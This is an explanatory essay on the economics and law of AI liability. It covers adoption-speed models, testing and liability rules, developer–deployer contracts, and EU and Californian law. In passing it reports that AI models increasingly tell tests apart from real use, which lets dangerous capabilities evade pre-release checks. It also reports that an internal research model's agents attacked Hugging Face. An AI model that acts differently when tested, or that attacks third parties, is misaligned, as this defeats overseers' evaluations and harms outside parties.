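In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) considered how quickly an economy should adopt such a technology. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students.

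Society starts with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster will ever occur. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20% initially and λ at 5% per year, so a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

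When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The expression in brackets is what a stuck sector loses, which is the output the old technology would have produced from then on plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is δ times that output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

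Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with damages of one to five times a sector's output and a one-in-two chance of being stuck with the new technology. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, adoption in every sector should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%.

In the model, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that is stuck with the technology suffers more if it grows quickly. Second, most of the benefits of fast growth lie far in the future, so a short delay at the start sacrifices little by comparison. If damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

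Firms decide by the same rule but replace δ with the part of the damage they bear themselves. In one illustration, a firm in a sector where damages are four times output counts only twice output. With the numbers above, firms would complete adoption after about 30 years at the lower growth rate and about 40 years at the higher one. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

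A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that a firm ignores. A single tax rate for all sectors would delay adoption but leave the order in which sectors adopt unchanged. A regulator could change the order by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman set aside charges imposed after a disaster, the closest equivalent to liability. They consider such charges similar to the tax in principle but doubt that a government would credibly impose them.

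The timescales are not reliable forecasts. The initial 20% comes from doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that all the numbers are very uncertain. Actual adoption has been much faster than in the example. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. That pace is too fast if the damages are as large and as hard to undo as the example assumes.

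### When early use reveals the harm

The case for slow adoption also depends on how society learns about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time whether a disaster is coming, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only when people use the technology.

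His model has two periods. A technology that turns out to be harmless brings a benefit in each period, and a harmful one does damage that exceeds the benefit. If society uses the technology at a fraction x of full scale in the first period, it discovers any harm before the second period with probability x.

Suppose full use of a technology would bring $1 billion of benefits per period, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and would also do $3 billion of damage per period. Ignoring discounting, society expects to lose $50 million in the first period. If it could learn nothing more, it should never adopt the technology. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can then stop, it continues only in the 65% of cases where the technology is harmless, which adds an expected $650 million in the second period. Full adoption at once is therefore worth $600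 million overall.

If adoption is irreversible, full use from the start would lose an expected $100 million over the two periods. Starting at about 46% of full scale and expanding only if no harm appears is worth about $100 million to society. Learning by doing therefore speeds up adoption here, even though society cannot undo it. If the initial chance of harm were 30%, society would adopt fully without learning, but would start at about 58% if it expected to learn.

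If a perfect laboratory test is available and the chance of harm is 35%, society should instead wait one period for the result. Waiting is worth $650 million whether or not adoption can be reversed, because nobody uses the technology before its safety is known.

Gans defines optimists as those who would adopt without further information and pessimists as those who would not. He compares first-period adoption with what each would choose if no learning were possible:

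| | Harm appears only through use | Time or laboratory tests reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption is reversible** | Faster | Unchanged |
| **Adoption is irreversible** | Slower for optimists, can be faster for pessimists | Slower for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table, and Gans's strongest case for going fast belongs in the top left. Which one applies depends on the kind of harm. A customer-service agent that misquotes refund terms does most of its damage gradually, its mistakes come to light as real customers use it, and the agency can switch it off. A single cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage also reveals the danger, but switching off the model afterwards does not undo the loss.

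According to Gans, laboratory tests work best when a technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when harm depends on how people react over time. His example is generative AI in schools, which may demotivate students at first but also offer them new ways to learn. Bengio and colleagues report that tests may also miss dangerous capabilities before release because AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. This strengthens the case for learning from use, but it also means the first users may be exposed to dangers nobody has measured.

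Early release also gives society an option, to stop using a harmful technology and avoid further damage. A developer's option to go bankrupt moves the loss to the victims without reducing the damage. Gans's argument for speed therefore supports a quick release when somebody will stop the technology's use in time, but a developer that expects others to bear most of the loss has a weak reason to stop it.

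### Combining mandatory tests with liability

A limited release can provide some of the information from real use while exposing fewer people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses how novel its AI system will be. More novel systems have more uncertain effects on outsiders. Before a full release, the developer can beta-test the system with a small group of users, and in the model this test reveals the harm perfectly. Without regulation, the developer has less reason to test than society does.

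In one model, requiring approval before release is not enough, because developers still have an incentive to create systems that are too risky. Liability alone leads to the best outcome if developers can always pay for the harm they cause, but it fails under limited liability. Combining liability with mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome even under limited liability, if tests are cheap.

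The $20 billion example helps explain why the combination works. If a test proves that the harm will occur, the developer with $2 billion in prior assets knows that it would earn $3 billion from a launch and then lose $5 billion, so it cancels the launch. Limited liability made the launch attractive only because there was a good chance of avoiding the loss, and the test removes that chance. Without liability, the developer would still earn $3 billion after a bad test result, so it would launch.

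The developer would voluntarily pay up to $0.4 billion for the test, because launching only after a clean result is worth an expected $2.4 billion (80% of $3 billion), compared with $2 billion for launching untested. Society should be willing to spend up to $2.4 billion, since without the test it would forgo the launch. If the test cost $1 billion, a regulator would have to require it, but could then leave the launch decision to the developer.

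This works less well when tests are inconclusive. If a bad result means only a 50% chance of harm, a developer with $2 billion in prior assets would expect to pay $2.5 billion and earn $3 billion, so it would launch, while society would expect to lose $7 billion. The developer would stop only if the chance of harm exceeded 60%, although society would expect a net loss from launching at any chance above 15%.

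The model also leaves out rivals. In the model, the main cost of testing is the revenue the developer forgoes by delaying full release. That cost may be high in a race, where competitors could take the developer's customers during the delay. A mandate that applied to all competitors would reduce it, but not if some of them operated where no such rule existed.

### Developers who underestimate the risk

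Even a fully liable developer launches if it believes harm is unlikely. A new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on disagreement between developers and society about the risk. It still finds that making developers pay for all the harm they cause leads to the right decisions when the two agree. When developers are more optimistic than society, they expect to pay too little. In the $20 billion example, a developer that puts the chance of harm at 2% instead of 20% expects to pay $0.4 billion and gain $2.6 billion, however large its assets.

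A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm. But the correct charge also depends on what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer puts a different value on a test and on its own exposure to the harm. The regulator cannot observe these beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

The 2026 version therefore recommends approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to full release or must be tested on a limited number of users. It then uses the test results to permit a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Because the regulator makes both decisions itself, it does not need to know what the developer believes. The 2023 version, by contrast, presented the lack of an approval requirement as an advantage of testing with liability.

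Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model as an example of limited release. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who argued in an interview that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". In their model, learning from users is worthwhile, but the regulator decides how many users there should be because the developer would choose too many.

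The recommendation defines what is best for society by the regulator's beliefs, so it cannot protect against errors in those beliefs. If the true chance of harm in the example were 2%, a regulator that believed it was 20% would block a launch worth $2.6 billion to society. A limited test could correct that mistake if its results were informative enough to change the regulator's mind.

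## Developers, deployers and users: models and contracts that divide the loss

In most of the models so far, one developer controls the whole risk. But in the booking example, the software firm could also have limited the agent's requests, and the travel agency could have paid someone to watch it. A common rule in law and economics places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When several parties can each prevent part of the harm at a reasonable cost, they all need a reason to act, and dividing one loss among them may not give them one.

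Suppose faulty requests from the booking agent cause an expected $100,000 of harm to guesthouses each year. The software firm can halve the risk by limiting requests, at a cost of $10,000. The developer can also halve it by retraining the model, at a cost of $20,000. If both act, the expected harm falls to $25,000 and the total cost to society is $55,000, compared with $60,000 if only the software firm acts and $70,000 if only the developer does.

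Once one firm has acted, the other's precaution prevents another $25,000 of harm. The developer will therefore retrain the model only if it bears at least 80% of the loss, and the software firm will limit requests only if it bears at least 40%. These shares add up to 120%, so no division of the loss leads both firms to act.

A court that could find out what each firm had done could solve this by making a firm that skipped its precaution pay for the whole loss. The firms could also solve it by contract. A software firm liable for all the harm would pay the developer $22,000 for retraining that saves it $25,000, but only if it could tell whether the developer had done the work.

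The Future of Life Institute (2023), a campaign group, argued that the firm supplying an AI system knows how it tested the system and what data it used for training, while the deployer may never learn this. It concluded that suppliers should bear more of the liability in such cases. However, moving liability to the supplier gives the deployer less reason to be careful.

### When the deployer cannot see the developer's care

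*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this conflict. In one example, a doctor chooses between surgery, which may harm the patient, and a safe, established medicine. She can first consult an AI system. With probability p, its advice is reliable and correct. Otherwise the advice is a hallucination, a plausible answer based on false information, and is right only half the time, by chance. The doctor can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some hallucinations.

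In the paper's numerical example, with each unit set here at $10,000, surgery is worth $40,000 to the doctor. It has a 30% chance of doing the patient $200,000 of harm, which would also cost the doctor $40,000 in reputation. A check costs $2,000 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Without the AI system, the doctor should not operate, because the expected loss of $72,000 exceeds the $40,000 gain.

If the doctor is liable, she bears every cost of her decision, so she makes the choice that is best for society. With these numbers, she ignores the AI system if its reliability is below about 14%. Between about 14% and 89%, she checks any advice to operate. Above about 89%, she follows the advice without checking it, because hallucinations are too rare to justify the $2,000 cost of checking.

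If the developer is liable whenever the doctor follows the system's advice, the doctor operates every time the system recommends surgery and never checks the recommendation, however unreliable the system is. A failed operation costs her $40,000 in reputation, which is no more than she gains from operating.

A doctor with more reputation at stake is more careful, but she still starts using the system too early and stops checking it too soon. If a failed operation would cost her $200,000 in reputation, developer liability leads her to use the system once its reliability reaches 10%, although using it is worthwhile only from 25%. She stops checking at 83% reliability, although she should continue up to 96%.

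De Chiara and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that developer liability can lead to too little use of AI. They suggest that a doctor who expects not to check the system's advice, and who fears for her reputation, may avoid a system she would have used if she were liable. But she could check the advice just as carefully when the developer is liable, and she would pay less when something went wrong, so a system worth using when she is liable should still be worth using at the same price and reliability. The condition in their proof can hold only if a check catches more than 100% of hallucinations, which is impossible. The model therefore supports the worry about careless use much better than the worry about too little use.

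### Why the best rule can change as AI improves

The analysis so far has treated the system's reliability as fixed, but the developer can pay to improve it. The doctor knows how reliable such systems generally are, but not how much this developer has improved its own, so she will not pay extra for an improvement. If she is liable, the developer therefore gains nothing by making one. A liable developer invests because each improvement reduces the damages it expects to pay.

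The table applies the paper's example to two starting levels of reliability. The net gain is the value of the surgery minus all the costs of harm, checks and development.

| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Final reliability | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm per case | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | $11,200 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | $9,900 |
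| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | $20,400 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | $21,900 |

At a starting reliability of 50%, the doctor's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements, but at 80% the reverse is true. With these numbers, the best rule switches from deployer liability to developer liability at about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that deployer liability can be better only if it leads the deployer to check, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is reliable enough.

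In the 80% case, however, developer liability produces the higher net gain but harms patients almost three times as often as doctor liability. Its net gain is higher because doctors who discover a hallucination cancel the operation, and some of those operations would have succeeded. About 66% of cases end in successful surgery under developer liability, compared with 57% under doctor liability. The calculation assumes that full compensation leaves a patient no worse off than before, which is hard to accept for death or serious injury.

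When an activity is worth doing even without AI, the doctor behaves the same way under both rules. Developer liability is then better because it improves the system.

The result depends on doctors being unable to observe how accurate each system is. If they could, they would pay more for a better one, and making them liable would lead to the right investment as well as the right checks. Trustworthy published tests would therefore weaken the case for developer liability in this model.

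De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the deployer, here a doctor, checked the system's advice. This gives the doctor a stronger reason to check, and she may sometimes do so needlessly just to escape liability. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, she might discover a hallucination, operate anyway and leave the developer to pay. Once the system is reliable enough that she no longer checks, the developer owes nothing and stops investing.

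Splitting the damages is another compromise. A larger share for the doctor improves her decisions but reduces the developer's investment, as in the guesthouse example. Without liability, both problems are at their worst, because only the doctor's reputation restrains her and the developer has no reason to improve the system.

These results assume that there is only one developer and that both it and the deployer can pay for any harm they cause. A software firm with $50,000 in assets could not pay in full for a $200,000 accident. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that it may then be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. In this example, the developer would owe the remaining $150,000, so it would have a reason to be careful about which firms it supplies.

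### When prices pass liability along

Liability affects prices as well as care. In the 80% example above, the developer can charge the doctor $20,400 per case if she is liable. If the developer is liable instead, it can charge her $26,500, because she no longer pays damages and expects a more reliable system. The extra $6,100 more than covers the developer's expected damages of $3,200 and its $1,400 investment. The developer can charge this much because it is the only supplier and captures the whole gain.

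Tsoy considers a case in which moving liability changes only the price. Suppose a travel agency expects to pay $10,000 a year for accidents, and a new law makes the developer of its AI system pay $6,000 of that. The developer raises its fee by $6,000. Each firm's profit stays the same, and so does its spending on safety.

Unlike the doctor, the agency knows how much the developer has invested, and the two firms negotiate over the agency's safety training as well as the fee. They therefore have the same reason to reduce accidents whoever is liable. When care is hidden, as in the doctor's case, the parties cannot agree on how much to take, so who is liable matters a great deal.

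In Tsoy's model, the developer underinvests in safety even when firms can see each other's safety work, because it does its safety training before negotiating fees with each agency separately. Its share of the benefit therefore depends on its bargaining power. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more safety training, but separate negotiations do not produce such a deal.

In Tsoy's model, a developer that captures half of the benefit and charges a subscription does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This assumes that general safety data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own data, so that four times as much general data does only twice as much good. Agencies that do their own training make up the difference, so customers may not notice. The final product is then equally safe but costs more to produce. It becomes less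 safe only if the agencies do no training of their own.

A law that creates new liability for the developer, instead of moving existing liability, has two opposing effects. It makes accidents more expensive, which gives both firms more reason to prevent them. But it also makes the service less profitable, so the firms sell less of it and gain less from making it safer. For example, if the new liability raises the cost of preventable accidents by 50%, the incentive to invest in safety also rises by 50%. If the developer must also pay for accidents that no training could prevent, and this cuts the profit margin by 40%, the incentive ends up 10% lower than before the law. New liability therefore works best when it covers harm that developers know how to reduce.

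Developers also need to charge a fee to pass costs along, and the developer of an open-weight model has no fee to raise because anyone can download the model and run it without paying. Tsoy assumes that such a model has had only basic safety training, and finds that products built on it are generally less safe because their makers do not benefit from a supplier's extra safety work.

These results apply to errors that increase with use and decrease with more training data, not to catastrophes. A developer can include the cost of frequent small accidents in its fee, but a judgment-proof developer has no reason to charge for harm it would never pay for.

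### How a safety rule for deployers can backfire

Governments can also require a minimum level of safety, and must choose which firms it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on deployers alone can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, the developer builds a system with some level of safety, and one deployer can then add more. Revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the one before. If they share revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.5.

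Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the firms had already chosen. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 even without help. By adding no safety, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue, so it adds none, and safety falls to 0.4.

| Requirement | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
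|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal revenue shares, any safety requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the deployer alone reduces safety. A strict requirement raises safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes nearly all the profit. Requirements on both firms double the safety level and make both more profitable than without regulation.

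The firms would not reach that outcome on their own. Once the developer has brought the system to 0.5, the deployer does best by adding only 0.25 and avoiding the cost of adding more. The developer expects this, so it does less itself. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, since a legal requirement would ensure that their business partners also contribute to safety.

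The effect also appears when the firms choose performance as well as safety. In an example with one developer and three deployers, a requirement on the deployers alone reduced safety in two of the three products. Adding a requirement on the developer prevented the decline.

Tsoy does not find this effect, because the deployer in his model aims for a target level of safety and does more if the developer does less. A requirement below the target changes nothing, and one above it increases safety. In the simple version of the model by Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, unless the law requires more, so the developer's neglect makes the final product less safe.

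Which model fits better depends on whether the deployer can fix what the developer neglected. A travel agency can train its chatbot on correct refund terms even if the developer never did, but it probably cannot remove a general AI model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A rule aimed only at deployers is more likely to backfire for risks that deployers cannot fix.

The models by Tsoy and by Laufer and colleagues both assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the requirement perfectly. The Laufer model also leaves out liability and harm to outsiders. However, a negligence rule that applied only to deployers could have a similar effect if courts expected deployers to make a product safe regardless of its condition when they received it.

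### What a contract between developer and deployer can change

Developers and deployers can shift liability between themselves by contract. A liability cap limits what one must pay the other, a disclaimer denies responsibility for certain losses, and an indemnity is a promise to pay the other party's losses or legal bills. A contract can also require the deployer to take precautions, such as keeping a log or having a person confirm each booking.

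A liability cap can weaken the developer's reason to prevent harm. Suppose the software firm pays the developer $30,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The booking agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 accident, and the developer could reduce this to 2% by spending $3,000. That would reduce expected harm by $6,000 a year, but it would save the developer only $900 because of the cap. The developer would therefore make the improvement only if the software firm could verify the work and paid for it.

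In 2023, Microsoft promised to indemnify paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such an indemnity can attract customers and also commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement. Customers cannot see how carefully a developer keeps its system from copying protected work, but they know it will have to pay if the system does so.

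The same promise of indemnity may make customers less careful. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, give the example of a music producer who asks an AI system for a melody and receives one almost identical to a copyrighted song. A producer who would have to pay the songwriter has a reason to look for similar songs before releasing the melody. An indemnity weakens that reason unless the contract makes the protection depend on a search. If it does, the developer needs a way to check whether the producer searched properly.

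Some developers warn that their models make mistakes and urge users to verify the output. De Chiara and colleagues note that such disclaimers may free the developer from some legal responsibility. In their model, shifting responsibility to users is worthwhile only if the users then check the output. If users ignore the warning, it shifts the loss to them without preventing any harm.

In principle, a contract could link payments to both the harm and whether someone checked the AI's output, giving each firm the right incentives whatever the law says. De Chiara and colleagues doubt this would work well in practice, because it is hard to prove whether that checking happened. Some liability rules also apply regardless of what the parties agree. For instance, the revised EU Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and limits firms' ability to escape product liability by contract.

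A contract between the developer and the software firm cannot bind the guesthouse owner, who never signed it. If the law lets her claim $200,000 from the developer, the $30,000 cap does not reduce her claim. The software firm may have promised the developer to cover such claims, but a firm with $50,000 can pay only a quarter of this one, so the developer bears the other $150,000.

If the law lets her sue only the software firm, the cap can reduce her compensation even though she never agreed to it and has probably never seen the contract. The software firm has $50,000 of its own and can recover at most $30,000 from the developer, so she receives no more than $80,000. Without the cap, the firm might have recovered the full loss from the developer and paid her in full. An indemnity from the developer could also help her by giving the firm more money to pay her, although its purpose is to protect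 the firm.

### The employee who approves the output

A deployer often acts through an employee who must approve what the AI system produces. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the doctor decides whether to check the AI's output, but an employee may not have that choice, because her employer decides how many cases she handles and what information she sees.

Suppose a travel agency asks one employee to approve 2,400 chatbot replies in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 12 seconds for each. A proper check takes two minutes, so she can check only 240 replies, a tenth of the total. If a proper check catches 80% of errors, she catches about 8% of all errors. Threatening to dismiss her after a serious error may affect which replies she checks, but it does not give her time to check the others.

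If the agency must pay for the chatbot's errors, it has a reason to hire more staff, use the chatbot for fewer tasks or buy a safer one. But if a court accepts the reviewer's approval as proof that the agency took due care, the agency can avoid liability by paying one salary. Making the developer pay whenever a person has approved the output creates a similar problem, because the agency then gains from collecting approvals whether or not anyone reads the replies.

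Good supervision can also reduce the developer's own efforts. The doctor's check catches 80% of hallucinations, so each improvement in reliability saves a liable developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would without the check. De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checks can therefore lead the developer to choose an inefficiently low level of accuracy. Greater personal blame for the professional can have the same result. If she fears for her reputation, she may refuse to rely on the system unless it is very accurate, and if that accuracy is too expensive to reach, the developer may stop trying to improve the system.

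Blame is more useful when the person could easily have checked the AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues mention Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose court filing cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. He could have looked up each case, whereas the travel agency's employee had 12 seconds per reply. To distinguish her situation from his, a court would need records of how much time she had and what she could see on her screen, and her employer holds them.

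## What laws and bills assign to whom

A victim who sues over an AI system often needs records that only the defendant has. The law determines whether the victim can get those records, which firms can be sued, which losses are recoverable and which defenses the firms can raise. Each of these rules affects how much a developer or deployer expects to pay, and therefore how much it gains by preventing harm.

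### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires EU countries to replace their 1985 product liability rules. It makes software a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They also apply to an older product if its maker later modifies it substantially, so they could cover a model released in 2025 and overhauled in 2027.

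A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This liability is narrower than strict liability in the economic models, where a firm pays for every harm it causes. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people will foreseeably use and misuse it, which other products it will interact with, and whether it can keep learning after release. A warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product. The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

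In the booking example, the software firm manufactures the agent, and the developer manufactures one of its components, the model. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, a victim can claim the whole loss from either firm. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the software firm's instructions. The travel agency only uses the agent, so it normally owes nothing under the directive. It becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on it.

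The firms cannot use a contract term, such as the developer's $30,000 cap, to reduce what they owe the victim, and national law cannot set a ceiling either. The firms can still divide the loss among themselves, within the limits of national law. A firm that builds a small developer's model into a product may even agree not to recover any of the loss from the developer. That agreement weakens the developer's reason to prevent harm, although victims can still sue the developer directly.

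### Proof and defences in the EU

The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has shown her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a logging requirement.

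If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Making it easier for victims to prove their claims could change the decision of the developer that pays for only 30% of the harm it causes. That developer skipped a $40 million testing programme because the tests would have cut its expected damages by only $30 million. The programme would break even if the developer's chance of having to pay rose from 30% to 40%, so a modest improvement in victims' chances could make the tests worthwhile. Court decisions have not yet shown how large that improvement will be.

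The rule on logs also gives firms a reason to keep records that might be used against them, but only where another law requires a log. In the EU, such duties come mainly from the AI Act, its general regulation of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later amendments delayed a core part of that act, so for now victims have fewer mandatory rules to cite.

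A manufacturer can still avoid liability through the development-risk defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence may be valuable to AI developers, since a new model can behave in ways that no existing test would reveal. Weil's objection to negligence also applies here, because a developer that pays only for discoverable defects has little reason to fund research that would make more defects discoverable.

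The recitals limit the defence by taking into account anything known while the manufacturer controls the product, including while it can still supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore cannot rely on what experts knew on release day if the danger becomes known a year later. Countries may also keep existing exceptions to the defence or remove it for particular kinds of product.

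A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in its product, but a court may reduce an award if the victim carelessly failed to install an update. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Losses the directive leaves out

If the guesthouse were in the EU, its owner would gain almost nothing from these rules. The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. The owner could not claim for her booking server or her reservations, but she could claim for the loss of any family photographs she kept on the server.

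A traveller who loses money because of wrong refund advice has no claim under the directive, which excludes purely financial loss. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not give rise to a claim either. Victims of these harms can still use other laws, but they may have to prove that a firm was at fault.

Even physical injury may fall outside the directive when it results from bad advice, because the directive counts AI systems as products but does not count information, such as the contents of an e-book. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, its maker may argue that the harm came from information, while the victim's family would argue that it came from defective software. The family has the better argument if the software generated the error itself, but a court will have to decide.

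The directive also exempts a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market or put it into service. This exemption could cover accidents during a developer's internal tests. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, by the law firm Dickinson Wright (2026), notes that OpenAI admitted an internal research model was the main cause of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

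In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled some of these gaps and would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc quotes the socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake".

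Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The directive already applies that principle when software injures someone. She asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development, which would go further because accidents at those stages may fall outside the current rules.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Her answer addresses prevention better than compensation, because the act sets duties for regulators to enforce but does not compensate a guesthouse owner for a lost month of bookings.

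### California removes an excuse

Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill became law on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Pillsbury gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect.

The guesthouse owner would still need a claim under existing law, such as negligence, because AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The software firm could not argue that the agent chose by itself to send thousands of requests, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen so many, or that the agency had switched off a limit on requests.

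AB 316 therefore changes incentives most where a court might otherwise have treated the agent as an independent actor whose choices relieved the firms of responsibility. If the dispute is about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, a defendant can make much the same case as before.

### Certificates and audits as protection from lawsuits

Some lawmakers have tried to reduce developers' liability in return for outside checks. One way to do this is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813 originally contained a strong safe harbour, but the version that became law has a weak one.

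The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could have tried to rebut.

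Under negligence, the developer in the earlier testing example expects to pay $200 million if it skips the $40 million programme and nothing if it runs the tests. If it could get a certificate without running them, it would skip them under full immunity. Under a presumption of care, it would skip them only if victims had less than a 20% chance of proving that it had been careless, because its expected damages would then be below $40 million.

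A certifier could prevent this by requiring the tests. Immunity would then encourage developers to run them, but would give developers no reason to take precautions the certifier had overlooked. If the private standard was too low, victims would bear the loss.

The governor signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers or deployers to undergo an audit. If someone sues, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a firm liable.

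A careful developer may still want an audit, since it can help persuade a court that the developer took reasonable care. A careless developer gains less, because victims can present other evidence. But a firm deciding whether to pay for an audit can't predict how much weight a judge or jury will give it.

The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for approving expert auditors. Audited firms may pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. This removes the most direct reward for a favourable report, though auditors may still hope for repeat business from satisfied clients.

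### Bills before the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would go further than either California law. It would let individuals, groups of victims and government lawyers sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. Unlike the EU directive, it covers financial and reputational loss, so it could help the guesthouse owner. However, it does not list companies among those who may sue, so she might have no claim if a company owned the guesthouse.

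Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care. The bill defines an AI system's design to include the choice of training data, the testing, and any unexpected skills and behaviours.

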